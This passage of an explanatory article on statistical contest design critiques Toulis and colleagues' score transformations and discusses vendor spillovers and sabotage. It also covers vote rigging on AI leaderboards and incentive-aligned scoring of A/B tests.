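as the number of units per contestant, k, grows. In other words, the estimate settles on the true performance $\chi(A_i)$, and its error is approximately normal with variance $\sigma_i^2/k$. If contestants don't affect each other's units, the sample mean qualifies by the central limit theorem.

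The contestant's score is $f(T_i)$, with the same function $f$ for everyone. Toulis and colleagues approximate the variance of this score with the delta method, a standard result that *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states and proves in general form. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance, so a small error in $T_i$ produces an error in the score about $f'(\chi)$ times as large, where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. The variance of the score is therefore approximately $f'(\chi)^2\sigma^2/k$.

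In the earlier example, a campaign with mean μ has a standard deviation of μ². The average over 25 customers then has a standard deviation of 20 if μ is 10, and 0.2 if μ is 1. The function −1/x has a slope of 1/x², which is 1/100 at 10 and 1 at 1. Multiplying each standard deviation by its slope gives 0.2 in both cases, so by this approximation the risky campaign's score varies no more than the cautious one's.

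### The constant-variance theorem

A function whose slope is always one over the standard deviation does this for every campaign. Statisticians call it a variance-stabilising transformation, and *Asymptotic Equivalence for Nonparametric Generalized Linear Models* (2024) gives a formal definition for a broad family of distributions. If outcomes with mean μ have standard deviation σ(μ), the transformation is

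$$f(\mu)=\int\frac{d\mu}{\sigma(\mu)}.$$

For Poisson purchase counts, where σ(μ) = √μ, this gives 2√μ. If the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, it gives a logarithm. If the standard deviation is μ², it gives −1/μ.

Statisticians normally use these functions to measure uncertainty. Suppose 100 customers buy an average of 4 items each. The square root of the average is 2, and its standard error is about 0.05 whatever the true purchase rate is. A 95% confidence interval for the square root therefore runs from 1.9 to 2.1, and squaring these gives an interval of about 3.6 to 4.4 for the rate itself.

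Toulis and colleagues apply the same functions to contests. Their Theorem 4.1 says that a design without interference is incentive-compatible if it meets three conditions:

- Each contestant's score is the same function f of its identifying statistic.
- The score has the same variance whatever action the contestant takes.
- The action that maximises f(χ) also maximises χ.

If f makes the variance of each score 1/k, the normal formula gives contestant 1 a probability of beating contestant 2 of

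$$P_1\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}\,\bigl[f(\chi_1)-f(\chi_2)\bigr]\right).$$

Contestant 1 can raise this only by raising $f(\chi_1)$, which is highest at its natural action. Neither contestant can change the spread of its score, so a weaker contestant can't gain by gambling and a stronger one can't gain by playing safe.

### Trying the reciprocal

In the example with standard deviation μ², a strong contestant ranked by the sample mean holds back to a mean of about 2.11 if its rival's mean is 1. Toulis and colleagues propose ranking by −1/average to prevent this.

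The table shows contestant 1's chance of winning when each contestant has 25 customers. Because the outcomes are normal, the sample mean is exactly normal, and calculating these chances doesn't require the delta method. The last column gives the delta method's prediction for comparison.

| Contestant 1's mean | Wins under the average | Wins under −1/average | Tests it wins with an average loss | Predicted wins under −1/average |
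|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.11 | 89% | 90% | 1% | 97% |
| 5 | 79% | 95% | 16% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 67% | 98% | 31% | 99.9% |

The reciprocal rewards contestant 1 for taking its natural action, but it does so by counting losses as wins. At a mean of 10, contestant 1's average is negative in 31% of tests. The negative reciprocal of a negative number is positive, so in those tests contestant 1 outscores a rival that made a profit. It also wins the 67% of tests in which it has the higher average, for a total of 98%. It loses only when its average falls between zero and its rival's average.

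Averages of −0.1, −10, 10 and 0.1 receive scores of 10, 0.1, −0.1 and −10. A tiny loss therefore scores highest, and even a heavy loss beats any profit. A vendor that could deliberately lose 1 on every customer would beat every profitable rival. If vendors can run such campaigns, the third condition of the theorem fails, because −1/χ is highest for a campaign that loses money.

The delta method doesn't predict any of this, because it replaces the curve with a straight line. At a mean of 10, an average one standard deviation too low is −10. The straight line gives it a score of −0.3, but its actual score is 0.1. The second condition also holds only approximately. The reciprocal of a normal variable has infinite variance, because the variable can fall arbitrarily close to zero, so the variance is constant only in the limiting distribution, not for the score in any actual test.

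### Why rescaling cannot change the winner

A firm could fix −1/average by placing every loss below every profit, but the score would then rank all results exactly as the average does. Contestant 1 would again win 67% of the time with a mean of 10 and 89% with a mean of 2.11, so it would hold back.

The same is true of any strictly increasing function f. If contestant 1's average is higher than contestant 2's, then f of its average is higher too. Applying f therefore doesn't change who wins on any possible set of data, so it doesn't change any action's chance of winning.

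Toulis and colleagues concede in a footnote to the 2018 version of their paper that order-preserving transformations do not affect incentives, and that the reciprocal would make no difference if outcomes could only be positive. This undermines the general method as well as the example. A variance-stabilising transformation has a slope of one over the standard deviation, which is always positive, so it preserves order wherever it is continuous. The reciprocal changes winners only because it is discontinuous at zero.

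A score can meet all the theorem's conditions and still leave the original problem unsolved. In the first vendor example, the weaker vendor chose between a natural campaign with mean 2 and variance 20 and a gamble with mean 1.5 and variance 100, against a rival with mean 9 and variance 1. Suppose the score is a smooth increasing function f of the average, with a slope of $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$ at 1.5, $1/\sqrt{20}\approx 0.22$ at 2, and 1 at 9. By the delta method, all three campaigns then have scores with the same variance, and the natural campaign has a higher f(χ) than the gamble, so the theorem's conditions hold. But because f is increasing, the vendor with the higher average always wins, and the weaker vendor still gains by gambling.

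The theorem goes wrong because it compares approximate chances of winning. The straight-line approximation at 2 is good for scores near 2, but the weaker vendor wins only if its average is near 9. More data improves the approximation for typical results, but it also makes the weaker vendor's wins less typical. As k grows, the approximation error and the difference between the two campaigns' chances of winning both shrink, and the theorem does not show that the error becomes smaller than the difference.

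With enough data, and if the contestants are not equally good, a contestant gains little by gaming a score that reliably estimates true performance. But the same is true of the untransformed average.

### The rival missing from Theorem 3.1

Toulis and colleagues also offer a more general result, Theorem 3.1, which allows for interference and for scores whose variance is not constant. Let v be the variance of the difference between the scores of contestants i and j, multiplied by k. The theorem says that a design is incentive-compatible if, for every rival and whatever the others do,

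$$\arg\max_{\alpha_i}\frac{f(\chi(\alpha_i))}{\sqrt{v(\alpha_i)}}=\arg\max_{\alpha_i}\chi(\alpha_i).$$

The numerator omits the rival's performance. It should be a difference between the two contestants, because contestant i's chance of winning depends on how far its score is likely to be above or below its rival's.

The first vendor example shows that this omission matters. With the average as the score, the weaker vendor's ratio is $2/\sqrt{21}\approx 0.44$ for its natural campaign and $1.5/\sqrt{101}\approx 0.15$ for its gamble. The natural campaign has the larger ratio and the rival has only one campaign, so the design meets the printed condition. But Toulis and colleagues use this example to show that ranking by the average is not incentive-compatible.

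Subtracting 10 from both vendors' scores exposes the same fault. The subtraction can't change who wins, but it changes the ratios to −1.75 for the natural campaign and −0.85 for the gamble, so the design no longer meets the condition.

The corrected condition for a contest between two is

$$\arg\max_{\alpha_i}\frac{f(\chi(\alpha_i))-f(\chi(A_j))}{\sqrt{v(\alpha_i)}}=\arg\max_{\alpha_i}\chi(\alpha_i).$$

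In the vendor example, the comparison on the left side is now between $-7/\sqrt{21}\approx -1.53$ for the natural campaign and $-7.5/\sqrt{101}\approx -0.75$ for the gamble. The gamble's value is higher, so the design fails, as it should. The proof in the paper's appendix includes the difference between the contestants but then relies on the printed condition, which leaves it out.

Even the corrected condition is not enough for three or more contestants, because it considers one rival at a time. Suppose two rivals have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1. A third contestant can score 9.1 for certain, or gamble on a score with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 100. The safe choice is better against either rival alone, winning 54% of the time compared with 50% for the gamble. But the contestant has to beat both rivals, which happens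 29% of the time with the safe choice and almost 50% with the gamble, because a very high score beats both at once.

Constant variance would avoid both problems if the scores were independent and normal. With v fixed, a contestant that maximises its own f(χ) also maximises the difference between its f(χ) and any rival's. Raising f(χ) also shifts its whole distribution of scores upwards without changing the shape, which improves its chance against any number of rivals. Theorem 4.1 therefore doesn't depend on the faulty condition, although Toulis and colleagues derive it from Theorem 3.1. Its weakness is that it treats the scores as independent and normal, which is only an approximation.

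### Does the transformation help pick the better contestant?

Besides honest play, an experimenter wants power, so that the best contestant usually wins. Toulis and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 starts with an incentive-compatible score that estimates true performance, and whose variance never falls as performance rises. It says that a variance-stabilising transformation keeps the design incentive-compatible and makes it more powerful if one of two conditions holds:

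- The transformation is convex, meaning that its slope never falls.
- The variance and one over the standard deviation are both convex functions of performance.

The first condition adds almost nothing. The transformation's slope is one over the standard deviation, so if the variance never falls, the slope never rises. The transformation can therefore be convex only if the variance was already constant.

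Purchase counts meet the second condition. For purchase rates $\lambda_1>\lambda_2$, the delta method gives the better vendor a chance of winning of

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{2k}\,\bigl(\sqrt{\lambda_1}-\sqrt{\lambda_2}\bigr)\right)$$

under the square root of the average. This is always larger than the chance that the earlier formula gives for the average itself, because the comparison reduces to $(\sqrt{\lambda_1}-\sqrt{\lambda_2})^2>0$.

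But the square root also preserves order, so the same vendor wins under both scores. With one customer each and rates of 4 and 1, the formulas give the vendor with the higher rate a 91.0% chance of winning under the average and 92.1% under the square root. The exact probability is 91.5% under both, if a coin toss settles ties, so the theorem compares two approximations to the same number. With one block of customers, an order-preserving transformation cannot affect the power of the design, though Toulis and colleagues acknowledge only that it "might not affect the power."

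### Adding up square roots across blocks

The transformation can change the winner if the experimenter applies it separately to several blocks of customers and then adds the results. Toulis and colleagues simulated two vendors in two blocks, running each design 10,000 times. The better vendor's purchase rates were 5 in the first block and 10 in the second, and its rival's were 4.25 and 9.95. The table shows how often the better vendor won.

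| Customers per vendor in each block | Sum of averages | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 65% |
| 10 | 67% | 72% |
| 25 | 77% | 82% |
| 50 | 85% | 91% |
| 100 | 93% | 97% |

With 500 or more customers, the better vendor won almost every time under both scores.

Toulis and colleagues suggest that the square root accentuates differences between purchase rates and plays down extreme results. A more specific explanation is that it changes the weight of each block. The square root is steeper at low rates, so a difference of 0.1 purchases counts about 1.4 times as much in the first block as in the second. In this simulation, almost all of the better vendor's lead was in the first block, which was also less noisy.

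They expect the square root to help in general, but it can also lower the better vendor's chance of winning. Suppose the better vendor's rates are still 5 and 10, but its rival's are 4.95 and 9.25. The total lead is still 0.8 purchases, but most of it is now in the second block. With 50 customers per vendor in each block, the normal formula gives the better vendor an 85% chance of winning on the sum of averages and an 82% chance on the sum of square roots.

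Small blocks create another difficulty, because the average of a square root is lower than the square root of the average. If a vendor expects one purchase in a block, the expected square root of its purchases is only 0.77 instead of 1. *Nonparametric regression in exponential families* (2010) recommends adding a quarter to a Poisson count before taking the square root, which raises the expected value to 1.02 in this case. The quarter is chosen to correct the mean rather than to make the variance as constant as possible. The mean matters more to an experimenter who adds up scores from many small blocks, because errors in the same direction accumulate.

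### The square root changes what counts as good

Adding square roots also replaces the firm's goal with a different one. A vendor with purchase rates of 9 and 1 scores √9 + √1 = 4, and one with rates of 4 and 4 also scores √4 + √4 = 4. Yet with one customer in each block, the first sells 10 items for every 8 the second sells. If the second vendor's rates were 4.2 in both blocks, it would have the higher expected score while still selling less. More data would then make the firm more likely to choose the wrong vendor.

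This can restore the incentive to game the score. Suppose the first vendor can move staff between blocks, changing its rates from 9 and 1 to 5 and 4. Its natural action is to stay at 9 and 1, which sells more. The table shows its chance of beating the vendor whose rates are 4.2 and 4.2 when each vendor has 100 customers in each block.

| First vendor's rates | Total rate | Wins on sum of averages | Wins on sum of square roots |
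|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 10 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 5 and 4 | 9 | 92% | 92% |

A vendor scored by the sum of averages does best with its natural action. If the score is the sum of square roots, the vendor does best by selling less in total and spreading its sales more evenly. If each vendor can instead set its rate in one block without affecting the other block, it still does best by selling as much as possible in both, but the vendor with the most sales may lose.

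### Scores that order the data differently

A new score changes a contestant's incentives only if it changes who wins for some sets of data. An experimenter can do this by using information that the average discards. In the example with standard deviation μ², the firm could rank contestants by the sample standard deviation of their results. Each contestant's sample variance is $\mu^4$ times a random factor whose distribution doesn't depend on μ. Raising μ therefore always raises the contestant's chance of winning, whatever its rivals do and however many there are. This holds with as few as two customers per contestant and needs no large-sample approximation.

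The standard deviation is also a much more powerful score in this example. With 25 customers each, a contestant with a mean of 2 beats one with a mean of 1 in 89% of tests ranked by the average and in more than 99.9% of tests ranked by the standard deviation. In this case, switching to the standard deviation makes honest play the best choice, which transforming the average could not do.

Outside the example, ranking vendors by how erratic their results are would be absurd, because a vendor could win by raising its variance without raising its average. The score works only if the firm knows that μ determines the standard deviation, that the relationship is the same for every contestant, and that no contestant can change it. Choosing a variance-stabilising transformation requires similar knowledge. If two campaigns have the same average profit but different variances, no function of the average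 can give their scores the same variance.

An experimenter can also transform each customer's result before averaging. In the earlier purchase example, the weaker vendor chased rare bulk orders of ten items, which raised its chance of winning with 25 customers from about 0.2% to 5%. If the firm averages the square roots of customers' purchases, a bulk order counts only 3.2 times as much as a single item. The vendor's natural campaign then wins about 0.3% of the time, and the bulk-order campaign less than 0.1%. This removes the incentive for that gamble, but the firm again undervalues vendors that sell a lot to a few customers. If it cares about total purchases, it may reject the best vendor even when nobody games the test.

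For experimenters who don't want to assume a particular distribution, Toulis and colleagues suggest studying nonparametric tests in future work. One such test compares every customer of one vendor with every customer of the other and counts how often each vendor does better. It can rank vendors differently from the average, and it has the same weakness as the median. A vendor that earns 10 from 51% of its customers and loses 20 on the rest would win 51% of the comparisons against one that earns 8 from every customer.

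Other researchers have changed what contestants can gain instead of how the experimenter scores them. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) keeps the ranking in Seel and Strack's betting model but changes the reward for each rank. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) studies A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In its setting, an informed agent decides whether to run a costly test and is paid based on noisy results after launch. The paper builds on research into strategic hypothesis testing, which designs statistical rules and contracts for self-interested parties.

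## What if one contestant's actions change another's results?

The scores in the previous section were designed for vendors whose campaigns affect only their own customers. When word of mouth carries a campaign to a rival's customers, one contestant's action changes the outcomes on another's units, which Toulis and colleagues call strategic interference.

### Campaigns that spread

In a model of word-of-mouth advertising, each vendor promotes a product to influential people outside the test. The firm then counts purchases by test customers who hear about the product from those people. A vendor's action is its choice of whom to approach.

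A vendor's campaign produces λ purchases per customer among its own customers and γλ′ among its rival's. Here λ′ is the rate the campaign would achieve if the rival's customers were the vendor's own, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that rate it achieves when they are not. Vendor 1's customers therefore buy $\lambda_1+\gamma\lambda_2'$ items each on average, and vendor 2's buy $\lambda_2+\gamma\lambda_1'$.

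True performance assumes that a copy of the vendor replaces its rival. Each customer then buys λ because of the vendor's campaign and λ′ because of the copy's, with no discount, so true performance is λ + λ′. But if the firm ranks vendors by average purchases, vendor 1's expected lead is

$$(\lambda_1-\gamma\lambda_1')-(\lambda_2-\gamma\lambda_2').$$

Each vendor therefore wants a high λ − γλ′. Suppose γ is 0.5 and each vendor can run either of two campaigns.

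| Campaign | λ | λ′ | Contribution to lead (λ − γλ′) | True performance (λ + λ′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Viral | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

If both vendors run the viral campaign, each averages 5 purchases per customer and wins half the time. If one switches to the contained campaign, it averages 6 and its rival 3. The vendor that switched wins about 84% of the time with one customer per vendor and 98% with four, by the normal approximation. The contained campaign is also the better choice against a rival that uses it, so both vendors run it, and the firm never sees the campaign worth 7.

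The ranking can also fail when nobody games it. If one vendor can run only the contained campaign and the other only the viral one, the firm will almost certainly hire the worse vendor, and this mistake becomes more likely as the number of customers grows.

### Why the firm can't subtract the spillovers

Even if the firm knows γ, it can't correct the averages for purchases that came from the other vendor's campaign, because it would have to work out four rates from only two averages.

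Suppose the averages are 6 and 3. Vendor 1 may have run the contained campaign and vendor 2 the viral one, in which case their true performances are 4 and 7. Or vendor 1's campaign may have had rates of 6 and 6 while vendor 2's had no effect, which would give the same averages but true performances of 12 and 0. No amount of data can distinguish these cases, so this design has no identifying statistic, the estimate of true performance that Toulis and colleagues' theorems require.

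### Testing each vendor in two groups

Toulis and colleagues solve this by collecting different data. The firm splits the customers into two groups, such as two campuses, and randomly divides each group between the vendors, producing four test sets. Vendor 1's campaign has a rate of $\lambda_1$ in group 1 and $\lambda_1'$ in group 2, while vendor 2's has a rate of $\lambda_2$ in group 2 and $\lambda_2'$ in group 1. In both groups, a campaign's effect on the rival's customers is γ times its effect on the vendor's own customers.

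If $Y_{gj}$ is the average for vendor j's customers in group g, the expected averages are

$$\begin{aligned}Y_{11}&=\lambda_1+\gamma\lambda_2', & Y_{12}&=\lambda_2'+\gamma\lambda_1,\\ Y_{21}&=\lambda_1'+\gamma\lambda_2, & Y_{22}&=\lambda_2+\gamma\lambda_1'.\end{aligned}$$

The firm now has four equations for four unknown rates. In matrix form, the solution is $T=BC^{-1}Y$, where C turns the rates into expected averages, $C^{-1}$ reverses this, and B adds up each vendor's two rates. For vendor 1 this gives

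$$T_1=\frac{(Y_{11}+Y_{21})-\gamma\,(Y_{12}+Y_{22})}{1-\gamma^2},$$

and swapping the vendors gives $T_2$.

Suppose vendor 1's rates are 4 in group 1 and 0 in group 2, and vendor 2's are 4 and 3. With γ = 0.5, vendor 1's customers average 6 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2, and vendor 2's average 6 and 3. The formula gives $T_1=(7.5-4.5)/0.75=4$ and $T_2=(9-3.75)/0.75=7$, which are the true performances.

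The design also corrects the incentive. Each vendor now has customers in both groups, so it gets credit wherever its campaign spreads. With n customers in each test set and true performances $\chi_1$ and $\chi_2$, vendor 1 wins with probability

$$P_1\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt n\;\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\;\frac{\chi_1-\chi_2}{\sqrt{\chi_1+\chi_2}}\right).$$

This always increases with $\chi_1$. With 25 customers in each test set, the contained campaign beats a viral rival 3% of the time, while a viral campaign would beat the same rival half the time.

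### What the design costs and assumes

Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$T_1-T_2=\frac{(Y_{11}+Y_{21})-(Y_{12}+Y_{22})}{1-\gamma}.$$

Spillovers shrink the gap in purchases by a factor of 1 − γ. Dividing by 1 − γ restores the gap but multiplies its variance by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Spillovers also raise total purchases by a factor of 1 + γ, and in a Poisson model this raises the variance by the same factor. Together they multiply the variance by

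$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The firm needs that many times as many customers to choose as reliably as it could without spillovers: 2.2 times as many if γ is 0.25, six times if it is 0.5, and 28 times if it is 0.75. (Toulis and colleagues drop a factor in the last line of their variance calculation, which would make the cost at 0.5 only 3.4 times. The slip doesn't affect their conclusion about incentives.)

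Toulis and colleagues say that the firm must know how interference works, for example that spillovers add to purchases, and must also know γ exactly. The firm needs to know less if it only wants to choose a winner. If γ is below 1 and the same for both vendors, its exact value doesn't affect the sign of $T_1-T_2$, so the firm can add each vendor's two averages and compare the totals.

The firm does need γ to estimate how good the winner is. If it wrongly assumed no spillovers in the example, it would estimate true performances of 7.5 and 9 instead of 4 and 7. The firm can't learn γ from the test, because the four averages fit any value from 0 to 0.5 equally well. Toulis and colleagues suggest statistical methods for an unknown γ, including giving it a prior distribution, but between 0 and 0.5 the estimate would depend entirely on the prior.

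The ranking can be wrong if γ differs between vendors. If vendor 1's campaign spills over at rate $\gamma_1$ and vendor 2's at rate $\gamma_2$, the expected gap in purchases is $(1-\gamma_1)\chi_1-(1-\gamma_2)\chi_2$. If vendor 1 is worth 4 with a γ of 0.1, and vendor 2 is worth 7 with a γ of 0.5, the gap is $3.6-3.5=0.1$, so vendor 1 is expected to lead even though it is worth less. Vendors therefore have a reason to lower their own γ if they can, perhaps with discount codes that only their own customers can use. The firm can make this harder by not telling vendors which customers are assigned to whom.

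A simpler approach is to give each vendor whole towns, chosen so that people in different towns seldom talk to one another. But neighbours' purchases may rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two customers' purchases in a town is 0.02, a thousand customers there provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

### Sabotage

So far, vendors have only avoided helping their rivals. They can also gain by harming them, because lowering a rival's average by one purchase helps as much as raising their own by one. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) describes how John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, sent salesmen in the 1890s to follow his rivals' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders.

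In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) defined sabotage as any costly action by one worker that reduces another's output. He argued that a firm that pays workers by relative performance should narrow the differences in pay because this makes sabotage less rewarding, although it also makes effort less rewarding.

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested this with 336 students. In each group, one student acted as a manager and chose how much more the best of three workers would earn than the other two. Each worker then chose a level of effort, which raised their own output, and a level of sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals. Effort and sabotage both cost money, and luck also affected output.

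Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, though less steeply than theory predicts. Compared with equal pay, the largest gap raised each worker's effort by about 21 units and sabotage by about 8. Each worker had two rivals, so sabotage cancelled about 16 of the 21 units. The remaining increase in output was not statistically significant. Some workers sabotaged others even under equal pay, when they had nothing to gain.

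Average sabotage was 9.5 when the instructions used neutral labels and 7.1 when they described an employer and employees and called the harmful activity "sabotage". The instructions changed the whole setting, so the word "sabotage" may not have caused the drop. When the manager and workers could exchange messages, sabotage fell to 4.4, partly because managers chose equal pay about twice as often, an option that a firm with only one contract to award does not have.

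Contestants can also distort the measurement of a rival's work. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, paid 160 students to fill and address envelopes for half an hour, in sessions of eight. Some were paid only for their own output, while others also competed for a $25 bonus for the best worker. In some sessions, the students' ratings of one another's output counted towards the result. A postal worker rated the same envelopes independently.

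The bonus raised output by about one envelope per student when only a supervisor's rating counted. When students' ratings also counted, they credited each other with about two fewer good envelopes than the postal worker did. They also produced about 2.5 fewer envelopes each than in the contest without peer ratings, and fewer than students who were offered no bonus. Only 60% of students thought that others would report their output correctly.

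Sabotage especially harms an experimenter who wants to find the best contestant. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in contests with three or more players, most sabotage targets the strongest players, because they are the greatest threat. Those players may therefore hold back early on or not enter. In one experiment, players who led at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than the others, so publishing interim results can make the best contestant a target.

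### A dispute between two advertising vendors

Companies rarely document sabotage in vendor tests, but a 2016 lawsuit between the advertising companies Criteo and SteelHouse shows how it could happen. According to Business Insider's *Ad tech company Criteo says its rival SteelHouse ran a 'counterfeit click fraud scheme'*, Criteo said it lost the shoe retailer TOMS as a client after SteelHouse won a head-to-head test. TOMS repeated the test at Criteo's request, and SteelHouse won again.

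TOMS credited each sale to the vendor whose advertisement the customer had clicked last. Criteo alleged that SteelHouse generated false clicks, often seconds after real clicks on Criteo's advertisements (AdExchanger, 2016). MediaPost's *Criteo Finds Brand Support In Lawsuit Against SteelHouse Click Fraud Case* explains that SteelHouse would then have received credit for sales that belonged to Criteo. A former TOMS employee said in a court declaration that the second test had made her suspicious.

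SteelHouse countersued, alleging that 52% of Criteo's clicks did not come from any known website or publisher. Criteo (2016) called the counterclaims "utterly baseless". In October 2016, the judge denied Criteo a preliminary injunction, according to a repost of a news report, *Judge denies Criteo's request to serve injunction against competitor* (2016). On 1 November, Criteo announced that both companies had dropped their claims. Its statement mentions no finding that either company had cheated.

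Last-click credit leaves a test open to this tactic, whether or not anyone used it at TOMS. If each vendor causes 100 sales and one takes credit for ten of the other's, the count becomes 110 to 90. The retailer could make false clicks useless by assigning each customer to a single vendor and counting all of that customer's purchases, whether or not they followed a click.

### Votes on AI leaderboards

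On leaderboards such as Arena, an AI provider could test variants privately and also try to influence the public's votes. In January 2025, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* tested vote manipulation offline, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. It found that adding only hundreds of manipulated votes could improve a model's rank.

Some of these votes did not involve the model that benefited. A model's rating depends on the strength of the opponents it has beaten or lost to, so a vote between two other models can change it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that such interference can occur even when nobody cheats. In a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, including or excluding one family of models moved others by up to four places in the ranking. Random variation explained only some of these changes.

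Deliberate manipulation had much larger effects. When Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 strategic votes to the data, some models rose by as many as 20 places. A rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. Entering extra models could raise the favoured model by up to 15 places, as could choosing prompts that suited it, and combining the two could raise it by up to 45. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

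The researchers did not test this on a live leaderboard, and their main results assume that voters can tell which models they are judging. They found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's size. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a rise that took 2,000 votes in their data might take about 100,000 there.

These experiments show that manipulation is possible, but they don't show that providers have done it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempts. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) summarises the defences that paper proposed, which include verifying voters' identities, limiting how often they can vote and detecting suspicious patterns.

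Checking voters does not stop a provider from entering extra models, so Fleisig and colleagues tested a scoring rule that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. The rule cut the largest gain from extra entries from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.7 places to 2.8. They also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that flooding the site with one kind of question would have less effect.

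## Do shrunken estimates and fresh data remove the reward for noise?

Contests for a high score also happen inside companies. Large online firms can run thousands of A/B tests of product changes a year. Typically, a product team decides what to test, and whoever is responsible for that part of the product decides which changes to launch. Nobody can observe a change's true effect, so the company rewards the team for the measured gain, which includes luck.

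In *Rewarding Noise*, Kessler (2026) argues that this helps explain why so many A/B tests are too small to be reliable. Dividing the same users among more tests makes every estimate noisier. But a team gets credit only for changes that score well enough to launch, so it benefits from lucky errors and loses little from unlucky ones. Unlike a vendor competing for one contract, the team can win many times, and its reward grows with the size of each measured gain.

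### Scoring by the posterior mean

In Kessler's model, the true effects of a team's ideas are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and more ambitious ideas have a larger τ. Each test gives an estimate x, whose error has standard deviation σ. (Kessler uses σ and τ the other way round.) The raw score is x itself. The alternative is the posterior mean,

$$s=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu),$$

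which pulls the estimate towards the average idea, more strongly the noisier the test. If μ is 0 and τ is 1, an estimate of 3 counts as 1.5 when σ is 1, but only 0.6 when σ is 2.

Suppose the company launches a change if its score exceeds κ, which is at least μ. Under raw scoring, the team's expected reward from each test exceeds the expected true gain by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\,\varphi\left(\frac{\kappa-\mu}{v}\right),\qquad v=\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

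where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This excess is the reward for noise, and it grows with σ. Posterior means remove it because each one is the expected true effect given the estimate. Over all the launched changes, the scores and the true effects therefore have the same expected total.

Suppose a team can run 10 tests of ambitious ideas or, with the same users, 40 tests of timid ones. Suppose also that ideas have no effect on average and that the company launches every change with a positive score.

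| Plan | τ | σ | Expected reward, raw scores | Expected reward, posterior means | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ambitious tests | 1 | 1 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 40 timid tests | 0.5 | 2 | 32.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Under raw scoring the team prefers the timid plan, which is worse for the company. Kessler proves that as the cost of running a test approaches zero, a team under raw scoring spends almost all its resources on running more tests and almost none on making them more ambitious. Automation and AI could therefore worsen the problem by making tests cheaper.

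Posterior means don't fully align the team with the company if every launch makes the product harder to maintain, because the team doesn't bear that burden. The company also has to know τ. If it assumed τ was 1 for both plans in the table, the timid plan would earn the team 6.6 and the ambitious one 2.8, so the team would again prefer the timid plan. Kessler's model avoids this by assuming that the company observes how ambitious the team's ideas are. To reduce the harm from an inaccurate prior, Mudd and colleagues let the amount of shrinkage vary from one experiment to another.

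### What changed at Amazon

Kessler, who works at Amazon, tested the theory on a busy part of the company's service where several teams run experiments. Amazon's central experimentation team had long reported posterior means, but it assumed a τ so implausibly large that these means were nearly identical to the raw estimates. The team updated its figures in February 2024. In May, the managers of this part of the service began using the new posterior means to score tests and decide launches, and in September they started blocking launches that broke the new rules.

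Kessler compared the five months from September 2023 with the same months a year later. The number of tests fell by about 15%, and the typical standard error fell by more than 30%. The estimated spread of true effects roughly doubled on the main measure of success and rose by about 60% on a secondary one. The signal-to-noise ratio, τ/σ, therefore more than doubled on both measures, but the increase was statistically significant only on the secondary one.

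Under the model, these estimates imply that the value of testing rose by about 60%, although the company launched less than half as many changes. The increase was calculated, not observed in sales, and the calculation assumes that launches have no maintenance cost.

Another part of Amazon's service kept raw scoring throughout. The number of tests there rose, but precision and the spread of true effects hardly changed. A company-wide trend is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

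The main weakness is that the managers changed their launch criteria at the same time as the score. Stricter criteria alone could have persuaded teams to drop weak ideas and run larger tests. Kessler also can't rule out other changes, such as a reorganisation. Running fewer tests doesn't fully explain the gain in precision, because dividing the same users among 15% fewer tests would lower the standard error by only about 8%. Teams probably ran longer tests or gave each one more users, as they would under either the new score or stricter launch criteria.

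### Why a significance threshold is not enough

A company might try to deter noisy tests by launching only changes with statistically significant gains. Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi (2026), in *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation*, prove that no fixed significance threshold always works. For any threshold, they construct a case in which the plan that is best for the team is worth nothing to the company, although another plan would have an arbitrarily large value.

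In their model, the team knows the true effect of every change and decides how many users to give each test. Let c be the threshold in standard errors, which is 1.96 at the usual 5% level. A change with no effect, tested on b users whose outcomes have standard deviation σ, earns the team an average of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt b}\,\varphi(c).$$

Suppose the team has 100 users, one good change worth 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 worthless changes, each with a standard deviation of 100. Testing the good change on everyone would earn the team about 5. Testing each worthless change on one user would earn it about 584 on average, while the company would gain nothing. A stricter threshold or a minimum test size would reduce this reward, but noisy enough outcomes could make up for either.

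### Paying for results on fresh data

Soumalias and colleagues at Meta propose splitting each test's users into two independent samples. The company uses the first to decide whether to launch the change and the second to set the team's reward. A lucky result in the first sample can still get a bad change launched, but it doesn't affect the second estimate. If a change has true effect μ and launches with probability p, the team's expected reward is μp, which is also the company's expected gain. Both therefore prefer the same plan, and the company doesn't need a prior.

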